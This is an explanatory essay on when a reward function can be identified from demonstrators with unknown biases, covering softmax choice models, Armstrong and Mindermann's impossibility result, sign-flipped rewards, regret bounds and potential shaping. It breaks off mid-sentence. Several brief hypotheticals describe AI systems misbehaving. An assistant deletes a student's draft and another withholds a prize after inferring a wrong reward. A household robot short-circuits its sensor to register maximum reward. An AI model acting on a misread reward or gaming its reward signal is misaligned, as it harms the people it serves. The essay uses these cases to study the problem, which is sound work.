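# When a reward function can be identified from demonstrators with unknown biases

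## Inferring a reward from choices

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to an untried tax or price. Machine learning researchers use it to give a robot, a car or a software assistant a goal that nobody knows how to write down. Both groups face the same difficulty because a choice depends on what a person wants and on how well they turn wants into actions, but only the choice is recorded.

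Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the difficulty with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would conclude that the student misjudged the time rather than wanted the late nights, because they know how often others underestimate the length of a task. An algorithm that treats every departure from the best plan as random noise cannot reach this conclusion, because random errors are equally likely in either direction. The student might just as well have overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. Building the wrong bias into the algorithm can lead to worse errors. If the algorithm assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the nights of writing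 are themselves the reward. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that therefore deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Reward, policy and planner

Both fields describe the chooser's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a), which economists call utility, gives a number for how good action a is in state s. Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. For the student, the state might be the number of days left and pages written, the actions might be writing and resting, and the transition probabilities would describe how many pages a day of writing adds.

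The demonstrator is the person whose choices an observer records. The demonstrator's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that they take action a in state s, and behaviour can reveal only this policy. The planner is the rule, including any biases, that takes a reward function and a description of the environment and returns a policy. Different planners can produce quite different behaviour from the same reward function. Shah and colleagues simulated several planners on a small grid with good and bad squares. An overconfident planner underestimated the chance of slipping and took the shortest route past the bad squares. An underconfident one made a long detour round them, and a short-sighted one walked to the nearest reward without considering the largest.

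Reward inference works backwards from the policy and the environment to the reward. If the planner can be any rule, any reward is compatible with the policy, so every working method assumes something about the planner.

### Why the policy is not enough

An observer could avoid having to infer a reward by copying the demonstrator's policy. This kind of imitation, called behavioural cloning, requires no assumptions about what the demonstrator wants or how they plan. But it also copies the demonstrator's mistakes, so a perfect copy of the student would miss the deadline too.

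One reason to infer the reward is to outperform the demonstrator. A chess program can learn to play better than any human by playing against itself, because its reward is known (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). With a reward function for writing papers, a program could similarly search for a better schedule than the student's. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) pursue this aim in settings where every demonstrator is imperfect, such as robot operators of differing skill or the human raters whose judgements developers use to train language models.

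The other reason is that environments change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both the economic and machine-learning work, describes several cases. In one, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while a reward learned in a form meant to be portable let the ant develop a new crawling gait. In another, economists wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so there was no record of Danes choosing under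 a low one. The economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other taxes. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A copied policy could not have supported the welfare claim, even if it had predicted the sales.

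Some researchers doubt that the reward is worth inferring. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats recovering the reward as harder than learning a good policy, and as impossible from demonstrations alone. The doubt seems right for a system that stays in the demonstrator's environment and only needs to match the demonstrator. Even in a new environment, the advantage of having a reward depends on the reward being correct. Rawat and Rust warn that if designers infer a car's reward from city driving and mistake features of city traffic for preferences, the car may fail on rural roads much as an imitator would.

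Steinhardt and Evans discuss a proposal, which they attribute mainly to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems much more powerful than today's should learn human values by reward inference. The stakes are highest here. As Steinhardt and Evans note, nobody observes human values directly, so the result can't be checked against them.

### The softmax choice model

In economics, dynamic discrete choice (DDC) infers utilities from sequences of choices among finitely many options. The machine-learning counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In a Markov decision process, the best policy almost always prescribes a single action in each state, so a single deviation would refute the assumption of perfect planning. Both fields had to deal with this problem because real people do different things in the same recorded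 state.

The usual repair is the softmax choice model, in which the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of reaching s with the choice still open. Three equations define the model:

V(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

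π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The second line, with the first substituted into it, is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form, except that V(s) is the largest of the Q values. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. It is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third line implies that the log-odds of one action against another, ln[π(a | s) / π(b | s)], equal the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). An observer who knows the policy can therefore calculate differences in long-run value directly, but inferring rewards from those differences is harder.

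Economists derive the equations from tastes they cannot observe. On each occasion, every action gives its reward plus a shock that the demonstrator knows and the observer does not. For example, the student might have a headache this morning, or a friend might be in town. The demonstrator always picks the action with the highest total, without randomising. Suppose the shocks are independent draws with mean 0 and scale 1 from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The softmax formula then gives the exact probability that action a has the highest total, and V(s) is the expected value of the highest total.

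The usual derivation in IRL has no shocks. The agent chooses the action probabilities directly and receives the reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the actions. In each state the agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) − Σ_a q_a ln q_a. Setting the derivative to zero makes Q(s, a) − ln q_a the same for every action, so q_a is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting this into the objective gives ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b), which is V(s) again.

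Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two derivations lead to the same values, the same policy and the same probabilities for every possible record of states and actions, so such data can't be used to distinguish them, however much is collected. The average shock to an action when the demonstrator chooses it is −ln π(a | s). Averaged over the actions, this is the entropy, which links the two derivations.

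The two readings still imply different things about people. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, though they mention a result that people who pay for information before a one-off choice also end up with softmax probabilities. A third reading, common in IRL, treats the randomness as error. Shah and colleagues state the softmax assumption this way, keeping the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation and making better actions more likely but not certain. For a single choice, the shock and error readings predict the same frequencies, but they differ on whether someone who turns down a good prize has lost anything by it. That difference matters a great deal to an assistant deciding whether to step in.

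The model makes two strong assumptions about the shocks. It assumes that they follow a Gumbel distribution, which gives simple formulas where a normal distribution would not, and that they are drawn independently on each occasion. A student's week-long cold violates the second assumption because it affects her choices several days in a row. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and attribute them to computational convenience.

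### What unlimited data could settle

Suppose researchers watched a million students like the one above. They would know almost exactly how often the students stayed up late, but not whether the students liked doing so. The remaining uncertainty is about identification rather than estimation, a distinction the economist Tjalling Koopmans drew in 1949. His definition, quoted in Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), sets samples aside and assumes "hypothetical knowledge of the probability distribution of the observations". In reward inference, this means assuming that the observer knows the policy exactly and asking what follows about the reward.

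A larger sample reduces estimation error, but it does not solve an identification problem. According to Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can do that. Villin and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. In any one environment, the reward can change in some directions without changing the softmax policy, and no number of demonstrations narrows the estimate along those directions. A better algorithm would not help, because, as Kang stresses, the failure comes from the model, not from any particular estimator.

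An explanation here is a reward function together with a planner, and two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same behaviour. The identified set of a quantity contains every value compatible with the assumptions and unlimited data. The quantity is identified, or point-identified, if that set has only one member, and partially identified if the set has more than one member but still excludes some values. Kim and colleagues work with a set of this last kind. They set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, and keep every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their limits.

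These definitions apply to particular quantities, so an observer may be able to learn one thing about a demonstrator but not another. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of the unknowns as identifiable when all observationally equivalent explanations give it the same value. Under this definition, the data may determine a comparison that depends on the reward function without determining the reward function itself. Identifiability also depends on the data and the assumptions, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) makes explicit for causal models. The question of whether "the reward" is identified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observations and the assumptions about the planner.

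Adding assumptions shrinks the identified set, but the inference becomes less credible as the assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Economists usually reach a single reward function by adding a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero in every state. Whether this is harmless depends on how they use the result.

### A person deciding whether to work for a prize

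Steinhardt and Evans describe a case close to the student's. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and puts it off until the last one. They used two models to infer her preferences from her behavior. The first assumed that she plans optimally apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a high probability to finishing the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. The second also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to immediate consequences, good or bad, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

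A smaller version, with two choices instead of nine days, shows what each assumption about the planner does. A person first chooses whether to work, at an immediate cost c. If they work, they later choose whether to claim a prize worth u. If they don't work, there is no second choice and the outcome is worth 0. Not claiming the prize is also worth 0. The person follows the softmax model with shocks of scale 1. Two tasks, A and B, require the same work but offer different prizes, and the observer has unlimited data on both.

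The later choice is easier to interpret because nothing comes after it, so the log-odds of claiming a prize equal its value, u. The person claims prize A 95.3% of the time and prize B 73.1% of the time, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 1. By the formula for V, reaching the later stage is then worth ln(1 + e^u).

| Task | Prize claimed | Value of prize, u | Value of later stage, ln(1 + e^u) | Work chosen | Log-odds of working |
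|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 3 | 3.05 | 58.2% | 0.33 |
| B | 73.1% | 1 | 1.31 | 32.9% | −0.71 |

The later stage of task B is worth more than its prize because the person may decline. On the shock reading, the stage yields an average of 1.31 whichever option the person chooses. Someone who claims gets 1 from the prize and an average of 0.31 from the shock, while someone who declines gets the full 1.31 from the shock. On the entropy reading, the 1.31 is the sum of an expected prize of 0.73 and an entropy bonus of 0.58. If the randomness were error and the person planned with the ordinary maximum, they would value the stage at only 1.

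At the earlier choice the person compares the cost of working with the later stage, and may not give that stage its full weight. Let the patience factor κ be the weight it gets. Then, in each task,

log-odds of working = −c + κ · ln(1 + e^u).

The observer knows the left-hand side and the value of the later stage, but the record contains neither the cost c, which is part of the person's reward, nor κ, which is part of the planner. Somebody who works on task A 58.2% of the time may hate the work and give the later stage nearly its full weight, or may mind the work only a little and give the later stage hardly any weight.

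## Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted

Both explanations of the choice to work on task A assume that the person follows the softmax rule and values the prize. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can learn nothing about the reward without assumptions of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the environment and the whole policy π. The observer still has to decompose the policy, which means finding a planner P and a reward function r such that P(r) = π. They call such a pair compatible with the policy.

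Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function r, some planner P gives P(r) = π. The proof takes P to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore rule out planners that could not produce the observed behaviour, but can never rule out a reward function.

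A planner that ignores its input is an implausible description of a person, but an observer who rejects it for that reason is relying on an assumption about people that doesn't come from the record of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

### Three degenerate pairs and a sign flip

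Three compatible pairs exist for every policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

- The indifferent planner returns π regardless of the reward, and they pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, so this person always does exactly what they want.
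- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with the negative of the greedy planner's reward. Everything this person does is the worst thing they could have done.

The step from greedy to anti-greedy works for any pair of planner and reward. The negated planner −P reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies P, so (−P)(r) = P(−r). If its input is −r, the two minus signs cancel and (−P)(−r) = P(r) = π. So if (P, r) fits the behaviour, (−P, −r) also fits it, although in the second pair the person wants the opposite and plans as if the sign of their reward were reversed.

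If the person deciding whether to work for a prize gives the later stage its full weight (κ = 1), the immediate reward for working must be 0.33 − 3.05 = −2.72 to match the observed log-odds of 0.33 on task A. Because this person chooses probabilistically, the greedy planner in the table is the softmax rule with κ = 0, under which the log-odds of each action equal its immediate reward. Under all five explanations, the person works 58.2% of the time and, after working, claims the prize 95.3% of the time.

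| Explanation of task A | Reward for working | Reward for claiming | Best plan under that reward, ignoring shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | −2.72 | 3 | Work, then claim |
| Mirror image of patient | 2.72 | −3 | Work, then decline |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 0.33 | 3 | Work, then claim |
| Anti-greedy | −0.33 | −3 | Don't work |

An assistant that believed the mirror image would make sure the person did the work and then withhold the prize. If the patient explanation were true, the person would get −2.72, the worst available outcome, instead of the 0.28 they would have got by working and claiming the prize.

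### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret is the true reward that someone loses by following a policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see their reward through a faulty channel. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers maximum reward. Without some limit on what the fault can look like, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is the corrupted one. In reward inference, the unknown planner corresponds to the faulty channel.

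The proof again compares r with −r. Let M and m be the highest and lowest total rewards that any policy can earn under r, and let G be what the assistant's policy earns. Its regret under r is M − G. Under −r every total changes sign, so the best attainable total is −m, the assistant earns −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

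In the table, M is 0.28 and m is −2.72, so the gap is 3. An assistant that can't tell whether the patient explanation or its mirror image is correct can limit its regret to 1.5 in either case by having the person work and then tossing a coin over the prize. If it instead picks one of the two rewards and maximises it, a wrong pick gives a regret of 3, because the best policy for r is the worst for −r. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem for the proportion of attainable value lost. In its simplest case, the true reward may be for being in either of two states. The best an agent can do is alternate between them, which loses half the value whichever reward is true.

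This part of the argument was not new. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient*, judged in a published report that the regret result added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The bound also concerns only the worst case. An observer with good grounds for thinking the mirror image improbable can expect a much lower regret, but those grounds need a source. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, so the observer cannot calculate it without assigning a probability to each planner.

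IRL researchers usually mean something milder when they call rewards ambiguous. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) assume that the demonstrator plans perfectly and distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers changes of unit and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart. It also covers the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards that really differ happen to lead to the same behaviour in the environment observed. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to eliminate experimental ambiguity.

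The sign flip differs from both because confusing a reward with its negative is as harmful as a mistake can be, and observing the person in more environments cannot rule it out. If P and r reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment, so do −P and −r.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that an observer cannot identify the reward function by choosing the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function. In contrast, scientists can rely on a preference for simplicity when they choose among the infinitely many curves that fit any set of measurements.

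They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the object. Suppose a program generates some compatible pair, (P, r). A few extra instructions turn it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs:

1. Apply P to r, which gives the policy π.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that always returns π, and attach the zero reward.
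3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that pays 1 for obeying π, and attach a planner that picks the largest of several numbers.
4. For the anti-greedy pair, do the same and then negate both parts.

Negating both parts of the original pair gives its mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if, for every starting pair, each of these four constructions adds at most c to the length of the shortest program.

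To prove this, let K be the length of the shortest program that generates a compatible pair. A program can produce the indifferent pair by generating that simplest pair and transforming it, so the shortest program for the indifferent pair has length at most K + c. By the definition of K, it can't be shorter than K. The shortest programs for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are within c of K for the same reason. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so the shortest programs for a pair and its mirror image differ in length by at most c. For the person on task A, the programs for the pair and its mirror image both contain the softmax formula and the numbers 2.72 and 3, and they differ in a couple of minus signs.

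The complexity of a planner-reward pair depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the pair that most people would endorse has the one-character program "0" and every other pair takes a million characters. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. This seems to me a weak objection to the argument, because finding the largest of several numbers or changing a sign takes a line or two in any ordinary programming language. A designer would also need to know which pair people would endorse before giving it a one-character program.

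The size of c is a more serious worry. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so an explanation only 10 bits longer than its rival is about a thousand times less probable. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very different probabilities. The NIPS reviewer made a similar complaint about the submitted version, which put no upper limit on its constant even though the number of rival pairs within the margin grew exponentially with it.

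A lopsided prior is little help with the sign flip, though. A programmer can describe a person as maximising a reward or as minimising its negative, and neither description is inherently longer. If the prior heavily favours one sign, the cause is probably a notational convention, which has no connection with what the person wants.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length. The indifferent pair still scores well, since it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slow, because its planner must run the policy once for each available action, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can extract the policy and run it just once. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but admits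 hybrids, such as one that models a person as acting by rote in half of all states and greedily in the rest.

### What remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but they do not establish how complex the pair that people would endorse is. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is well above the minimum, and they give three informal arguments for this claim, their Conjecture 9. If the endorsed pair were instead the simplest, Occam's razor would select it, and the degenerate pairs, which a program can build from it, would be slightly longer.

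One argument is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of their planner would have to explain why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and give the exact percentages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about error contain information that the policy lacks, since they vary between cultures, between people in the same culture and even within one person. When two psychologists argued with their subjects about a puzzle about risky choices, some subjects changed their minds about which answer was rational. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into preferences.

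As it stands, the argument from intricacy does not establish Conjecture 9. The conjecture requires the endorsed pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, and that program must be enormous, since it has to reproduce everything a human does. An intricate pair could still be the simplest way to generate that behaviour. The long history of failure is also weak evidence, because physicists spent centuries without a full set of laws, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

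A better argument is that the endorsed pair contains extra information. It can be used to calculate how far the person falls short of the best policy in every state, so a program for the pair must contain enough information to generate both the behaviour and this list of errors. For the degenerate pairs the list is trivial, because it shows either no error anywhere or the same error at every step. If no short program can extract the real list from the behaviour, the endorsed pair must need a longer program than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann made this an explicit assumption in the version they submitted to the conference. The reviewer first called it strong and unjustified, then found their explanation convincing, and in the later version the claim became a conjecture.

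Given how brains evolved, I doubt that the shortest description of human behaviour contains a recognisable reward and planner, but nobody has proved it either way. Even if it did, the simplicity proofs show that the mirror image of that pair would be almost as simple.

A broader objection is that the argument proves too much, because a physicist could also describe the universe with an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists every event in order. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong's short defence of the result, replies with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory and general relativity are equally good for making predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still lead to vastly different outcomes when an AI system maximises those preferences.

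That reply is mostly right. Physicists ask what would have happened under other conditions as well as what will happen, and a law that merely lists events gives absurd answers to the first question. But physicists can often create those conditions and observe the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so there is no further experiment on behaviour to run.

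### Evidence beyond behaviour

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because speech is behaviour too, and a complete policy already includes the answers a person would give to every question. When the student who missed her deadline says she wishes she had started earlier, an observer can treat the remark as evidence only by assuming something about how remarks relate to wants. The mirror-image explanation still fits, because in it she speaks as well as acts against her own wishes.

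Looking inside the demonstrator is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat. Her opponent Bob has played very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she is ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. In this hand, one reward is the exact negative of the other, and both explain the call.

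If Alice were a program, its code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below a half. A reader could tell them apart as long as a function named "card estimate" did what its name said. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what its parts represent. This replaces an assumption about the planner with one about the meaning of neural activity, which may still be progress because researchers can at least test what a group of neurons responds to. One could also watch Alice play other hands, including some in which she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting such behaviour already requires many assumptions.

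A third source is a set of cases in which the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) interprets the impossibility result as meaning that researchers must either assume a model of the demonstrator's behaviour or learn one from data. It takes the second approach, as Shah and colleagues did, and trains on demonstrations paired with their reward functions, which provide information that behaviour alone does not. The method requires that people err in new cases much as they did in the training cases, and that the training rewards are correct.

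### The assumptions people share

People seem to manage without any of this. Readers of the story about the student agree that she misjudged the time, though they have no access to her brain. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people recognise one another's goals even from actions that fail, and can step in to help before the failure happens. With the impossibility result alone, it's hard to see how they could do this, or why they would so often agree.

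Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the result applies to human observers as well. Since observation and simplicity can't produce the agreement, people must share other prior beliefs about "which reward functions are more likely and what constitutes approximately rational behavior". Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations alone. The system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built to imitate the human ability relies on the normative assumption that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Such assumptions are usually strong in practice. Rawat and Rust's survey shows that both economists and IRL researchers still infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward.

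I find this answer convincing as an explanation of the agreement, but people can agree on a false assumption. The agreement is also only partial. People agree about the student but disagree about risky gambles, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreements about rationality as evidence for Conjecture 9. Unfortunately, an AI system would most need guidance on the contested cases. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives an example. A system might conclude that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and that his habit is a mistake. It might equally conclude that he would love heroin, since he would act that way after trying it, and that his failure to try it is the mistake. With a suitable planner, each theory fits his behaviour perfectly. Both are less silly than the anti-greedy planner, and a ban on degenerate pairs would not exclude them.

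The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar position before the impossibility proof appeared, but from a more practical direction. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) supposes that a designer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The designer must then find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open even for a simulated person in a toy world, and suspected that advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that the question was badly posed than to answer it.

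Christiano's argument starts from the aim of outperforming the demonstrator. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but here a perfectly accurate model of the person only allows a system to imitate them. To do better, the system must separate the person's errors from the behaviour worth keeping, which requires a model of those errors. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing that model, because it doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. There is also no obvious principled substitute. Christiano suggests that if we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not the objective researchers want to infer.

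Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly correct. He expects reward inference to work for driving from one place to another, but doubts that it can work for designing a city or running a company.

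## What stays undetermined when the planner is known

Suppose an observer correctly assumes that human error follows the softmax model. This rules out the mirror image, because a softmax planner who dislikes the prize would not claim it 95.3% of the time. Even if the observer also knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, infinitely many rewards still fit the behaviour, and some of them lead to very different predictions once the environment changes.

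### From choice probabilities to values

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the log-odds, leaving differences in long-run value. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, introduced in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993). *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) summarises their theorem as establishing a one-to-one mapping between the values of the actions and the probabilities of choosing them. The observer can therefore recover differences in value from choice probabilities under any known distribution of shocks, not only the one that gives softmax choices.

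The demonstrator's randomness helps identify the reward. A perfect planner who always claims a prize shows only that it is worth more than nothing, whereas a softmax chooser who claims it 95.3% of the time shows that it is worth 3.

But the inversion gives only the differences in value between actions in the same state. Adding the same amount to the value of every action in state s multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. An observer of the student can learn how much better writing is for her than resting on a given evening, but not how good an evening it is.

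That missing level matters because of the soft Bellman equation, which an observer can rearrange as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β E[V(s′) | s, a],

where E[V(s′) | s, a] is the average value of the next state after action a. To find the immediate reward for writing, the observer has to subtract the value of the states that writing leads to, and choices don't fix the level of those values.

### More unknowns than observations

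In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the degrees of freedom left in the reward once the policy is known. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. With 10 states and 2 actions, for example, the observer has 10 numbers from which to work out 20 rewards.

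The gap is much wider if the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs are also unknown. Beliefs about what follows from each action add nk(n − 1) unknowns, which is 180 in the same small example, and the discount factor adds one more. The observer now has 201 unknowns and still only 10 numbers. The observer can infer the beliefs from what actually follows each action only under rational expectations, the assumption that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, which did not hold for the student who expected her paper to take two weeks.

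Economists usually trace the formal result to Rust (1994), who showed in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes* that these models are not identified in general. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that even under rational expectations, the researcher must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action. For any choice of these, exactly one set of utilities for the other actions fits the data. A different discount factor gives different utilities that fit equally well.

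As a result, no record of choices can show that a person looks ahead at all. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with proving that every model of a forward-looking person is observationally equivalent to a model in which the person ignores the future. It also follows that data on choices and states cannot refute the model, as Abbring and Daljord (2019) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They report that researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value, such as 0.95, although estimates vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice.

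A deadline makes the last choice easy to interpret, because nothing comes after it. But Magnac and Thesmar found that knowing the values at the final date is far from enough to identify the reward, because the researcher also needs the utility of the reference action in every period. Cao and colleagues found that a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same in every period, the final payoff is known, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. For the student, an unchanging reward function would mean that an evening of writing is exactly as unpleasant the night before the deadline as it was three weeks earlier, which I doubt many students would accept.

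### One task, many costs

The person deciding whether to work for prize A shows the problem with a single unknown on each side. The reward for not working and the reward for declining the prize are both 0 by assumption, and the observer knows that the later stage is worth 3.05. The log-odds of working are 0.33, so

c = 3.05κ − 0.33.

Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that for every patience factor κ, exactly one cost of working fits the data. The data therefore narrow the possibilities to a line of pairs of κ and cost, but can't determine which pair is the person's.

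The last column of the table shows what each explanation predicts if the rules change so that a coin toss after the work decides whether the person may claim the prize or gets 0. The person knows the odds, so the log-odds of working become −c + κ · 3.05/2.

| Patience factor, κ | Cost of working, c | Work chosen under present rules | Work chosen with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 58.2% | 23.2% |
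| 0.6 | 1.50 | 58.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.108 | 0 | 58.2% | 54.1% |
| 0 | −0.33 | 58.2% | 58.2% |

If κ is below about 0.11, the cost is negative, so the person enjoys the work. A helper who took over the work would save them 2.72 if they are fully patient, but would take away a small pleasure if they ignore the future.

Beliefs enter the equation in the same place as patience. Someone who gives the later stage its full weight, but wrongly believes there is only a 60% chance of being allowed to claim, has log-odds of −c + 0.6 · 3.05, the same as someone with correct beliefs and κ = 0.6.

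The shape of the shocks' distribution matters less in this example. If they were normal with the same variance, the cost at κ = 1 would be 2.69 instead of 2.72. Their scale matters more, since doubling it would double every inferred reward. Inferred rewards are therefore in units of the shocks' scale, and an observer can't compare two people's rewards without assuming something about how erratic each of them is.

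### Potential shaping

With the discount factor and the beliefs settled, there is a simple description of every reward that fits. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s).

To see that the policy stays the same, guess that the new values are Q(s, a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s), and substitute them into the soft Bellman equation:

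r_h(s, a) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′) | s, a] = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] − h(s) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

The two terms in h(s′) cancel, so the guess is correct. Every action in state s loses the same amount, h(s), so the log-odds don't change.

The change adds β h(s′) to the reward for an action that leads to state s′, then subtracts h(s′) from the reward at the next step. Discounted by β, the subtraction cancels the addition. Over a lifetime, the only term left is −h(s) for the starting state, which the person's actions can't alter.

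Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this transformation in 1999, and researchers call it potential shaping. Designers use it to give a learning program hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it preserves the best policies of a perfect planner. For a softmax planner Cao and colleagues prove a converse as well, that no other reward fits. Combining the soft Bellman equation with the formula for ln π gives

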